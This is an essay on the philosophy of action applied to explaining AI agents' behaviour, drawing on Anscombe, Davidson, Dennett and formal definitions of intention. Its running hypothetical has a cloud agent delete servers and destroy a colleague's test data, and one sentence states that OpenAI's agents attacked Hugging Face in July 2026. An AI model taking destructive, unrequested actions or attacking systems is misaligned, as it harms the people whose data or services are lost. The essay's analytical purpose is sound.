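# Explaining the actions of AI agents by their intentions, reasons and context

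## What it is to explain an action

To explain an action is to say why someone did it. People do this constantly, without any theory, when they say things like "She sold the car because she needed the money" or "He went out to get milk." The philosophy of action studies what such explanations claim and when they are true, and its main terms (reason, motive, intention) come from talk about human beings. People now ask the same question about AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision and sometimes delete a database or enter a system they weren't asked to enter. People dealing with the consequences want to know what the program was trying to do, what it took to be true and what led up to the action. Whether such an explanation can be true of a program depends partly on what makes any explanation of an action true.

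### From one prediction to a course of action

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by observing, choosing an action and observing again. In most current agents, a large language model, which is a program that continues text, chooses the actions. Many of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as run a command, open a web page or delete a file. The people who start the agent give it a stated objective, which is the task, instruction or reward as they expressed it. The agent's execution trace is the record of what it saw, wrote, called and received.

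Research on explaining AI developed around simpler systems. A program that reads a loan application and returns a risk score computes one output from one input, and a standard explanation ranks the features of the input (income, age, debts) by how much they moved the score. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that such explanations miss much of what people want to know about an agent. They call an agent's run a trajectory and represent each step $t$ as a triple $(s_t, a_t, o_t)$: the agent's internal state, the action it takes and what it then observes. Success or failure depends on the whole sequence of triples, and so do the answers to most questions about the run, such as why the agent picked a particular tool, abandoned a strategy or carried an early mistake through to the end. Suppose an agent deletes a server at step 40 because it misread a list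 at step 12. Ranking the inputs at step 40 will at best identify a wrong note in the agent's memory, without showing how the note got there.

The same researchers tried both approaches. On an ordinary classification task, two standard ranking methods gave stable results (a rank correlation of 0.86). On two sets of agent tasks, the rankings could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success over many runs, but they did not reliably identify which constraint the agent had broken in a particular failed run. A language model that read each trace and marked violations against a checklist was better at identifying them. By its labels, failed runs showed inconsistent state tracking (roughly, the agent losing track of the current situation) 2.7 times as often as successful ones. This is a correlation based on one model's labels of other models' behaviour, so it is weak evidence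 about what caused the failures. The case for taking the whole run as the thing to explain rests on what the questions are about, not on this result.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a firm tells an agent to cut its monthly cloud bill, the rent it pays for computers in someone else's data centre. The agent looks through the account and finds two plans. Plan A deletes idle servers, which saves $9,000 a month but destroys test data that a colleague keeps on them. Plan B shrinks the servers to a cheaper size, which saves $6,000 a month and destroys nothing. The agent takes plan A. Why did it do that?

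Here are four answers, each of a different kind, and each of which might be false:

- Purpose: it deleted the servers in order to make the bill as small as possible.
- Story: the finance team asked for savings on Monday, the agent listed the servers, it found that nobody had used them for a month or marked the data as needed, and it deleted them.
- Mechanism: it computed a score for each plan from the dollars saved and executed the plan with the higher score.
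- Counterfactual: if plan B had saved 10, it would have taken plan B.

Three of these come, more or less, from *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which sorts explanations of driving by their sentence patterns. A purpose-based, or teleological, explanation has the form "x happened in order to bring about y". A mechanistic explanation has the form "x happened because y happened" and relies on some stable principle of how things work. For example, the car stopped because it ran out of gas, and it would stop again under the same conditions. A counterfactual explanation describes how events could have gone differently. The paper does not list story-based, or narrative, explanations, which put the action into a sequence of particular events and circumstances. These overlap with mechanistic explanations, since both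 cite things that came before, but a story need not claim that the same sequence would produce the same result again.

One purpose-based explanation is that the agent deleted the servers to cut the bill, as instructed. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanation, reports that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. If the foil is plan B, which also cuts the bill, then "to cut the bill" doesn't explain the choice, because it fits both plans equally well. To explain the choice, we have to credit the agent with a stronger aim, which is to cut the bill by as much as possible. Nobody at the firm asked for that, so this explanation needs evidence beyond the stated objective.

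When the foil changes, so does the useful answer. If the colleague asks why the agent deleted her data instead of writing to her first, the size of the saving doesn't answer her question. She needs to know that nothing on the servers carried her name and that no step in the run called for checking who owned them. Miller also reports in his survey that people pick one or two causes out of a very large number as the explanation. Someone explaining the deletion to the colleague will pick different causes from someone explaining it to the finance team, and both explanations can be true.

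How good the mechanistic answer is depends on the agent's policy, the rule by which it selects actions in each situation. If a programmer wrote a rule that ranks plans by dollars saved, the answer is complete and anyone can check it in the code. But if the policy is a language model, the rule consists of a vast number of learned parameters that nobody can simply read, so "It computed a score for each plan" is a guess about what happens inside the system.

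Counterfactual answers are of two kinds, which Gyevnar and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians. The first kind changes the circumstances, as in "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped". The second changes the action, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have run them over". Only the second hints at what the stopping was for. In the cloud case, the matching pair is "if plan B had saved 10, the agent would have taken B" and "if the agent had taken B, the bill would have been 3 higher". The first of these is a claim about the agent, while the second is arithmetic and is true whatever led the agent to choose as it did.

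All four kinds of explanation can be true of the same action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Jess, who went to the hospital to reassure her father, because she always goes on Tuesdays, because she is a dutiful daughter, and because her father was in intensive care. Explanations conflict when two of the same kind compete, for instance when one person says that the agent acted to save money and another says that it acted to get rid of the data.

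### Intentional under a description

Deleting the servers and destroying the data were the same event. If the agent deleted the servers on purpose, did it also destroy the data on purpose?

Elizabeth Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that one action has many descriptions, and that the person acting may know what he is doing under some of them and not under others. An action can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another, so we need to specify a description when we ask whether it is intentional.

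Her test for whether an action is intentional under a description is whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. In that sense, a positive answer "gives a reason for acting" (quoted in Frey 2023), where a reason is a consideration in favour of the action. Many sentences containing "because" do not give a reason. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives only a cause. "I killed him because he killed my brother" gives a reason, though it also refers to something in the past. A person can reject the question by saying "I did not know I was doing that" or that the movement was involuntary. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question but has no reason to give.

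Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into the supply of a house because he wants the people who live there dead. Asking "Why?" at each stage leads to the next description of what he does. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to fill the water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people. The descriptions form an ordered series, in which each later one states an intention with which he does the earlier ones.

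The cloud agent's deletion has a similar series of descriptions, if the question applies to it. The agent sends a command in order to delete the servers, deletes the servers in order to stop the charges, and stops the charges in order to cut the bill. "Destroying the test data" is an equally true description, but it isn't part of the series because destroying the data is not a means to any later step. The saving would still be 9 if the disks had been empty.

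If the agent knew about the data, its case resembles one of Anscombe's, in which a man pumps water he knows is poisoned and says that he did not care about that, he was only doing his job. She holds that this reply is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional. But she immediately asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying what they are. The same worry applies to machines, since a language model can produce a sentence like the man's whether or not it is true.

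Her account includes a stricter condition. Someone who does one thing in order to bring about another must treat the objection "but if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. Suppose the firm has paid for the servers a year ahead, so deleting them saves nothing this year. If the agent reads this and deletes them anyway, then either it did not delete them in order to cut this year's bill or it failed to take in what it read. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, also notes that the question "Why?" brings out the descriptions in the reverse of the order in which the agent reasons from end to means. An investigator reading a trace who starts from the command and asks "Why?" therefore reaches the bill last, although the agent's planning, if it planned, began there.

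According to Richter's *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, Anscombe sees an intention as an aspect of the act, not a prior event that causes it. That may seem to suit AI agents, since an observer could find the series of descriptions in the trace without looking for an event inside the model. Frey also stresses that for Anscombe observers can usually see what other people are intentionally doing. But the account also depends on what the agent knows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) presents it, an agent who acts intentionally knows the answer to "Why?", and people typically know what they are doing without having to look. A language model asked why it deleted the servers will nearly always answer, but the answer would look the same whether the model was reporting what it was doing or reading its own log and guessing, as a stranger might.

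### Having a reason and acting on it

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, published the most influential alternative in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Many philosophers then held that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that, on their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's paper did more than any other to overturn that consensus.

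Davidson holds that an agent's "primary reason" for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it. The flip also alerts a burglar, which the man neither wanted nor expected, so he lit the room intentionally but alerted the burglar unintentionally. So far, Anscombe and Davidson would classify these descriptions of the action as intentional or unintentional in much the same way. Davidson also claims that the attitude and the belief together cause the action.

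Davidson's argument that reasons are causes rests on the observation that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that reason being why he did it (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Citing the reason explains the action only if he acted *because* he had it, and Davidson saw no good way to make sense of that "because" unless it was causal. His opponents replied that a reason explains an action by redescribing it, or by setting it in a context or a pattern. But a reason that played no part in the action can fit the context just as well as the one that did. So a story about an AI agent can name the wrong reason even if every event in it is real and every step makes sense.

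The opponents also argued that reasons and actions are too closely tied in meaning to be cause and effect, because someone who gives the reason has already said what the action was. Davidson answered that we can describe a patient's pain as the event the dentist's drilling caused, and the pain and the drilling are still two events.

Davidson himself raised a difficulty that has been harder to resolve. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and count in favour of it, yet he did not let go intentionally. They have to cause the action "in the right way", and philosophers still disagree about what that way is; some, including Anscombe, thought the problem hopeless. In a software version of the case, the cloud agent, looking for savings,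 draws up a list so long that it crashes a maintenance script, and the crash wipes the servers. The bill falls by 9 and the objective was among the causes, but the agent did not delete the servers in order to cut the bill. So a true explanation by reasons seems to require that the matching belief and desire caused the action, but that isn't sufficient.

Davidson also came to think that belief and desire were not enough to account for intention. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is not yet any action for a belief and a desire to explain. Much later work therefore treats an intention as a commitment to bring about an outcome, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and this commitment guides what the agent does. Michael Bratman, who developed the idea, stressed that people tend to keep such commitments without reconsidering them and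 work out the means as they go.

The distinction between having a reason and acting on it survives these disputes, and it matters most for AI agents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on reasons, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it and one that ministers will mention. But some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and the government may have introduced the tax because of those shares. Both considerations were present, so to explain why the country has the tax, we have to say which one produced it.

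The same entry distinguishes the reason someone acts on from the fact that explains the act. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona, as he sees it, is that she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so her infidelity cannot explain the killing, but the fact that he believes in it can. Likewise, if the cloud agent deleted the servers because it had wrongly recorded them as empty, the explanation cannot be that they were empty, but it may well be that the agent had recorded them as empty.

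Suppose plan A saved 3 more than plan B and took a single command, whereas shrinking the servers would have taken dozens. Both considerations appear in the trace, but the agent's final report mentions only the money. Every figure in the report could be accurate, and the saving could still be a reason that the agent had but did not act on. This matters to the firm in practice because it affects which instructions would change the agent's choice. If the agent chose plan A for the extra saving, telling it to count the lost test data as a cost of more than 3 should turn it towards plan B, but if it chose plan A because it took a single command, that instruction would not change its choice.

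## Whether AI agents have intentions to cite

Asking whether the cloud agent chose plan A to save money or because it needed only a single command assumes that the agent acts on considerations. The explanation "It deleted the servers to cut the bill" attributes an intention to it. Philosophers disagree about what must be true of a machine for such an explanation to be correct. Some require only that attributing the intention lets us predict the machine's behaviour well. Others require a state inside the machine that represents the goal and causes the action. Still others think that the language model is playing a character and that the intention belongs to the character, as the intention to avenge his father belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor.

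### Prediction as the test

Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as rational. The predictor works out what the system should believe, given what it has encountered, and what it should want, and then expects it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett thought that being predictable in this way is enough for a system to have beliefs and desires. Anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is, by his definition, an intentional system (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). Philosophers call this view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, illustrate it by noting that beliefs and intentions help explain what people do but not what apples do. They argue that language models are like people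 in this respect when they use a newly invented name to refer to something, because intentions explain this more easily than the details of the program do.

On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Beliefs and desires are therefore attributed together, and a single action fits many combinations of them. An agent might delete servers because it wants the lowest possible bill and believes they are idle, or because it wants the test data gone and knows the data is on them. Its next action may show which explanation is right. If the delete command fails, an agent that wants a lower bill should look for savings elsewhere, while one that wants the data gone should try another way of wiping the disks.

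*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the same reasoning to characters in a simulated village, each run by a language model with a written description and a memory. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. These agents consult their goals when they decide whether a new observation deserves attention, so an observer can predict this character's behaviour well by assuming that it wants a party. Coding agents offer a stronger case. Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as breaking an objective into smaller goals, writing code across several files, running tests and revising the plan when something fails. This behaviour is hard to describe briefly without saying what each step is for.

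The same authors think that instability may be the most serious threat to such attributions. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a language model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the steady pursuit of one goal. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess need not share the goals of one that wrote poetry yesterday. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behavior. The first reply is enough for explaining one run of one agent, since the intention only has to last as long as the run. The second needs much more independent evidence, because almost any answer can look like an attempt to please someone.

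An animal's goals are also easier to guess than a language model's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses for an animal, whereas nobody has a comparable list for language models. Chatbots present a further problem because nearly everything they do is talk. If a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it relies on. An agent with tools is easier to interpret in this respect. If the cloud agent writes that the servers are in use and then deletes them as idle, the deletion is evidence about which claim it took to be true.

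### Thermostats and real patterns

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting. We can predict this by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 17. If successful prediction is enough for something to have intentions, the thermostat has them, and saying that an AI agent has them too tells us very little about the agent. Dennett accepted much of this. He described his view as "the broadest liberalism" (quoted in Shevlin, 2026, *Three frameworks for AI mentality*) and thought its generality was worth going against a few intuitions.

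List is stricter, and would treat a system as choosing only if that explanation is clearly better than one that leaves choice out. The thermostat fails this test because the mechanical explanation is simpler and explains just as much. He says the same of a chess computer, which we can describe by a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. (He adds in a note that if we need the computer's scoring function to write down this rule, we may not have removed choice from the explanation after all.) Nobody can write a usable rule of this kind for an agent built on a language model, and List suggests that attributing intentions is justified when non-intentional explanations become practically infeasible. I don't think infeasibility is enough by itself, because the intentional explanation must also be a good one. Nobody can predict a storm molecule by molecule, but attributing wishes to it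 wouldn't help us predict it either.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) proposes three conditions for an agentic system: it must produce actions toward an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat meets only the first. If it is wired backwards, so that "on" cools the room, it will keep cooling a cold room. A system that was heating the room *in order to* warm it would have some way of noticing the problem and switching over. The conditions come in degrees. On the second, the paper ranks a language model without tools below a self-driving car, because the car models what steering and braking do, while the language model has only correlations between prompts and responses. An agent that runs a command and reads the result, however, gets evidence about what its actions do.

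Dennett also held that the intentional stance is more than a convenient way of talking. He said it works because it picks out "real patterns" that exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and that someone who ignored beliefs and desires would miss. An engineer who could calculate every voltage in the data centre would correctly predict the command that deletes the servers. But she might not see what this run has in common with one in which the agent cancels an unused software licence. Both are ways of cutting the bill, although the electrical events are quite different.

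List thinks that this still makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. He treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. If we can explain a system well only by citing its goals, that is evidence that it really has goals, just as the success of theories that mention gravity is evidence for gravity. This seems to me the better position for anyone investigating an agent, because it allows that we can predict an agent well while attributing the wrong goals to it.

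### States inside the network

Davidson held that a reason must have caused the action it explains, which leads naturally to the demand that an agent have inner states. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Shevlin sets against Dennett, held that believing or wanting something means standing in a certain relation to a structured inner representation that causes behaviour. On this view, two systems could behave alike even if only one had beliefs.

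In some artificial agents, beliefs and desires are easy to find because a designer put them there. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require that an agent's beliefs and desires cause its actions and that an observer can trace each action back to them. They use a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent can go left, go right or first fetch a cue, and it may end up with cheese or a shock. Its beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to hidden states of the maze. Its desires are a separate set of numbers representing which observations it favours, and an observer can read them directly. The agent updates its beliefs, scores its possible courses of action by what it expects to observe and learn, and takes the best one.

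A language model comes with no such labels, so researchers usually search with a probe, a small separate program that tries to read some fact off the model's activations (the temporary numbers inside the network while it processes a text). Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes could then detect from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In another test, the researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model played equally well in games that began with that move, which is evidence against its having memorised games.

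A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. So researchers also change the activations and check whether the output changes to match, and Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies in which it did. They add three conditions from the philosophical literature: the model must reason with its inner states in recognisable ways, the structure of the states must mirror the structure of what they represent, and something like selection must have produced the states. They argue that language models meet these three conditions as well as the first two, that the information is present and that the model uses it.

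Even so, Othello-GPT's board representation records the current state of the game, which makes it comparable to a belief and not to an intention. To find an intention in the cloud agent, researchers would need to find activations that encode the outcome it is working towards, and distinguish them from activations that only register the words "cut the bill", which a probe could find in any competent model that had read the instructions. They could then apply List's account of causal control, on which a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not perform the action without the state, and would still perform it with the state in other, similar circumstances. Researchers could replace the state for "lowest possible bill" with one for "some saving, nothing lost", leave the agent's record of the servers unchanged, and see whether the agent switches to plan B. Then they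 could repeat the swap with other cloud accounts and reworded instructions. If the agent's choice matched the new state each time, and such states normally persisted from one step of a run to the next, they would be functioning as intentions.

Some critics think language models have no intentions to find, since they are "just" predicting the next word. Shevlin answers with David Marr's distinction between levels of description. A scientist can describe the human sense of temperature by what it is for, by how it compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or by the nerves that carry those signals, and none of these descriptions rules out the others. This rebuts the argument that next-word prediction excludes intentions, but it gives no reason to think that a description in terms of goals is true of any particular model.

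How much a search for these states could settle also depends on how closely they must resemble human ones. Shevlin mentions an account on which beliefs grow stronger when left alone and evidence against them feels unpleasant. Language models almost certainly don't have beliefs of that kind. But he compares the question to the study of eyes, where the light-sensitive cells of vertebrates and insects work by different mechanisms. A definition of vision based on the vertebrate cell would exclude insects, so a biologist interested in vision generally would use a broader one. States that meet a similarly broad definition seem to be enough to explain an agent's action, provided that they cause it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

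### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) distinguishes a simulator from the characters it produces, called simulacra. The simulator is the language model together with the procedure that picks each next word and the interface around it. It has no goals of its own, but a character can appear to have goals, to the extent that the model plays it convincingly. There is also no true self underneath the characters. When users trick a chatbot into making threats, they bring out another character, which the model can play because it learned from text that includes every sort of human behaviour. On this view, "it deleted the servers to cut the bill" may be true of a character, in the same way that "Hamlet stabs through the curtain to kill the king" is true.

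Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends the related view that people who use chatbots are engaged in make-believe. He proposes this because standard theories of meaning imply that chatbots' output is meaningless, since nobody produced it with the intention of communicating, yet people learn things from it and sometimes do well to trust it.

The role-play view fits some odd cases well. Anthropic had a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Shevlin recounts that Claudius announced it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claudius had no body, and nothing in the system could have carried out the plan. Interpreters who take the announcement as a statement of intention will predict badly, but they will not be surprised by it if they take it as a line that a human shopkeeper might say.

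Shevlin's main objection is that playing a role normally requires somebody to play it. An actor's character sounds angry because the actor intends to make him sound angry. The same holds for informal games, such as the one in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), where two players, Roberta and Callum, make up a story about a queen and a bard. Roberta can mostly predict what Callum's bard will do because both players have much the same picture of the bard's psychology. If a language model has no mental states, the predictability of its characters needs another explanation.

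A defender can answer that the training text does. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist parlour game in which each player adds to a text after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result is a readable story that nobody planned. He thinks the comparison fits older models, which drifted from voice to voice, but not current assistants, which keep a consistent character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents. I find this only partly convincing. Developers trained those assistants to be consistent, and that training could explain the consistency without an actor behind it. The objection does show that something in the system keeps track of the task over many steps. An explanation of the deletion has to mention that something, whatever we call it.

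Shanahan and colleagues concede that if a dialogue agent can send email or use other tools, the distinction between merely role-playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". When the cloud agent's character deletes the servers, the data is really gone, whereas the actor playing Polonius gets up after Hamlet stabs him.

Some evidence also suggests that the role doesn't account for everything a character does. *ANIMASK* (2026) reports an experiment with 40 simulated stories and six language models from different providers. Each model played characters with detailed profiles of traits, relationships and goals. At each decision point, the researchers paused the story, removed the profile and recorded what the model would do without it. Where the two choices differed, the model was more cautious without the profile. So the profile determined who the character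 was, but the model also influenced how drastically the character acted. The stories were invented, and the model's influence may not be toward caution in other settings. But if the result carries over to real tasks, "it was playing a ruthless cost-cutter" would be at most a partial explanation, since another model in the same role might not have deleted anything.

### Options

List argues that explaining an action by an intention typically assumes that the agent has several options, evaluates them in the light of its goals, and picks one on that basis. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she could have voted for another. An agent with only one option could not use its goals to choose. So anyone who explains the cloud agent's deletion by its intention must accept, perhaps without noticing, that it could have done something else. List says that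 if the agent also controls what it does, it has free will in a modest sense that requires neither consciousness nor moral responsibility.

The obvious objection is that a computer program could not have done anything else, because the exact state of the machine, including any random numbers it uses, determines the next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let $s$ be the exact state of the computer and $m(s)$ a description of that state in terms of the agent's beliefs, goals and situation. Only one action follows from $s$, but many other exact states $s'$ share the same description, $m(s') = m(s)$, and different actions may follow from some of them. So more than one action may be possible at the level of $m$, even though the machine is deterministic. List thinks the same is true of people and their brains.

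Options in this sense are easy to find, because any sufficiently vague description leaves several outcomes open. A description of a falling coin that omits its spin, for example, leaves open both heads and tails. List therefore requires that the description in terms of options belong to the best explanation of the system. This makes his options only as secure as the case for treating the system as an agent, so his argument can't convince someone who doubts that case. It does imply, though, that a person who insists that the cloud agent had no alternatives shouldn't go on to say that it preferred plan A.

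Dennett himself did not always require alternatives for an action to be free. His example was Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. Dennett regarded the refusal as free because Luther was its author, even if he couldn't have acted differently. List answers that Luther could have recanted by going against his values, but wasn't prepared to.

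The requirement has a more ordinary use in incident investigations. The explanation "It chose plan A over plan B because A saved more" is false if plan B was never available. The agent's account may have had permission to delete servers but not to resize them, or the agent may never have found plan B. Investigators can check both possibilities before concluding that the agent cared more about saving $3,000 than about a colleague's data.

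### Whose intention it would be

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List also responds to an objection by the philosopher Sven Nyholm. AI systems act only when people set them going, so Nyholm would describe what they do as a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage the machine's agency. List replies that an agent can be dormant between tasks, like a hibernating animal, and still make choices while it is active. But Nyholm's point raises the question of what "it" refers to in an explanation like "It deleted the servers to cut the bill", which the arguments so far have not addressed.

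The trained model is one candidate for what has the intentions, but the same model may be running thousands of tasks at once for people who want incompatible things. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him discuss how they behave without deciding whether the beliefs are real. He identifies each quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread and its memory, rather than with the model or any piece of hardware. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, objects that philosophers will eventually have to say whether a quasi-belief is a belief. An agent's actions can be predicted without settling this. But a quasi-desire that is only a summary of behaviour doesn't produce anything, so an explanation that names what produced an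 action will eventually need an answer.

For agents with tools, the thread needs additions. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the language model is only one part of an agent, alongside its memory and tools. List likewise attributes choice to the whole system, as we say that a person chose and not that her brain did. It is therefore natural to attribute most intentions in an execution trace to the running agent, with its instructions and memory.

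Several agents working together may form a larger agent. List points out that economists routinely explain a firm's actions by its goals, and Miehling and colleagues argue that a system of fairly simple agents can have a kind of agency that its members lack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so this possibility is not just theoretical.

The intentions might instead belong to the people who deployed the agent. Researchers wrote the party into the villager's description, and the firm asked for a lower bill. Goldstein and Levinstein call the desires we attribute to such agents parasitic on explicit instructions. Yet employees also get most of their goals at work from someone else, and we still say they intend to reach them. The agent may also choose the means. Miehling and colleagues describe this kind of agency as autonomy over means, without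 autonomy over ends. The firm intended to save money, but if anyone intended to do it by deletion, it was probably the agent.

Suppose the cloud agent's memory contains a note from an earlier month: "Finance was very happy with the biggest possible cut." The agent reads the note and takes plan A. If the intention to make the bill as small as possible belongs to the running agent, the note helps explain where that intention came from, and the firm can address it by correcting the note. Other firms that use the same model have no particular reason to worry. If instead the trained model tends to push any number in its instructions as far as possible, the note made no difference, other firms should expect similar deletions, and the developer would have to fix the model.

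The explanation changes again if three agents shared the work, with one setting a savings target of $9,000, another listing the unused servers, and a third deleting whatever was on the list. In that case, the third agent sent the command in order to clear the list, and the aim of saving as much as possible belongs to the agent that set the target, or to the group. If the finance director wrote the note herself because she wanted the old servers gone, the deletion served her purpose, though it may have served others too.

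The firm can test some of these answers with the method of *ANIMASK*. It can restore a copy of the account as it was just before the choice, remove the note, and run the agent several times, since a single run may differ by chance. If the agent now usually takes plan B, the note mattered and the explanation should mention it. If it still takes plan A, the firm should look at the rest of the instructions, and then at the model.

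## Testing intention by what would change the choice

When the firm removes the note from its agent's memory and runs the agent again, it is testing where an aim came from. To test what the aim was, an experimenter can keep the agent the same, change what its options would bring about, and check whether it still has a reason to choose as it did. Several computer scientists have turned this idea into mathematical definitions of intention. Under these definitions, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other option would have been at least as good to the agent had that option guaranteed the same outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them to make them grow.

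### The cloud bill

Suppose the cloud agent cares only about the monthly saving. Deleting the servers (plan A) saves $9,000 and shrinking them (plan B) saves $6,000, so it prefers plan A. If the provider promised a refund that brought the saving to $9,000 under either plan, plan B would be as good as plan A. The agent therefore intended the saving.

In the next case, the data loss is guaranteed instead, because a technician will wipe the test data tonight whatever the agent does. Plan B still saves only 6, so the agent has the same reason to prefer plan A. It therefore did not choose plan A in order to destroy the data, even if it knew the data would be lost.

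The answer changes if the saving of 9 comes from destroying the data. Suppose the provider charges 9 a month to store the data, shrinking the servers would save another 6, and the agent can carry out only one of the two plans. If the technician is going to wipe the data anyway, plan B yields 15, with 9 from the wiped data and 6 from the smaller servers. Plan B is then better than plan A, so the agent intended to destroy the data as a means to the saving.

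The table adds two agents that care about the data itself. A guarantee passes the test when it makes plan B worth at least as much as plan A.

| What the agent cares about | Plan A | Plan B | B, saving guaranteed | B, data loss guaranteed | B, both guaranteed | What it intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The saving only | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 | The saving |
| The saving, less 1 if the data is lost | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | The saving |
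| The saving, plus 1 if the data is lost | 10 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 | Both |
| The saving only, when losing the data is what saves the 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9 | Both |

The test gives the same result for an agent that mildly dislikes losing the data as for one that doesn't care. If the agent mildly likes losing it, neither guarantee is enough alone, and plan B reaches 10 only with both. So a usable definition has to allow for sets of outcomes. It also has to exclude sets containing outcomes that make no difference. For the agent that cares only about the saving, guaranteeing both outcomes passes the test even though the data loss contributes nothing.

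### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) meets both requirements. Its definition of intention is meant to support judgements of moral responsibility, including those that AI agents might make. The paper describes an agent by its utilities, which are numbers for how good each possible state of the world is to the agent, and by the probabilities the agent gives to different causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which can be used to work out what would follow if something outside the model set one variable to a chosen value.

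Under this definition, an agent intends to *affect* an outcome if, with that outcome fixed at the value the agent's action would give it, some alternative would be at least as good as that action. The outcome may also belong to a larger set that meets this condition when all its outcomes are fixed together, provided that no smaller set would do. The definition includes larger sets to handle cases like that of Louis, who plants a bomb at a lunch table because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true. Guaranteeing only one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither.

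An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a cancerous lung, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to *bring about* the result it most prefers among those it considers possible. They admit that "intends" sounds wrong when success is unlikely, since someone who buys a lottery ticket only hopes to win the jackpot.

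This addition causes a problem that Ward and colleagues illustrate with a recommender system. The system knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama, chooses what to show, and scores if the user watches. It can match the user's preference or show something addictive that anyone would keep watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its best possible score even though it did nothing to make this happen. The 2018 definition implies that the system intends to bring about watching only when the user is asleep. Watching that results from the system's own choices doesn't count as intended, because it isn't the best outcome available.

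### The definition in full

Ward and colleagues define intention for particular outcomes in particular circumstances. They mean the intention *with which* someone acts, as when a person writes with the intention of finishing a paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's 1963 paper treats this phrase as a way of redescribing what the person is doing, not as a reference to a state or event in her. Ward and colleagues likewise set aside intentional mental states and intentions for the future.

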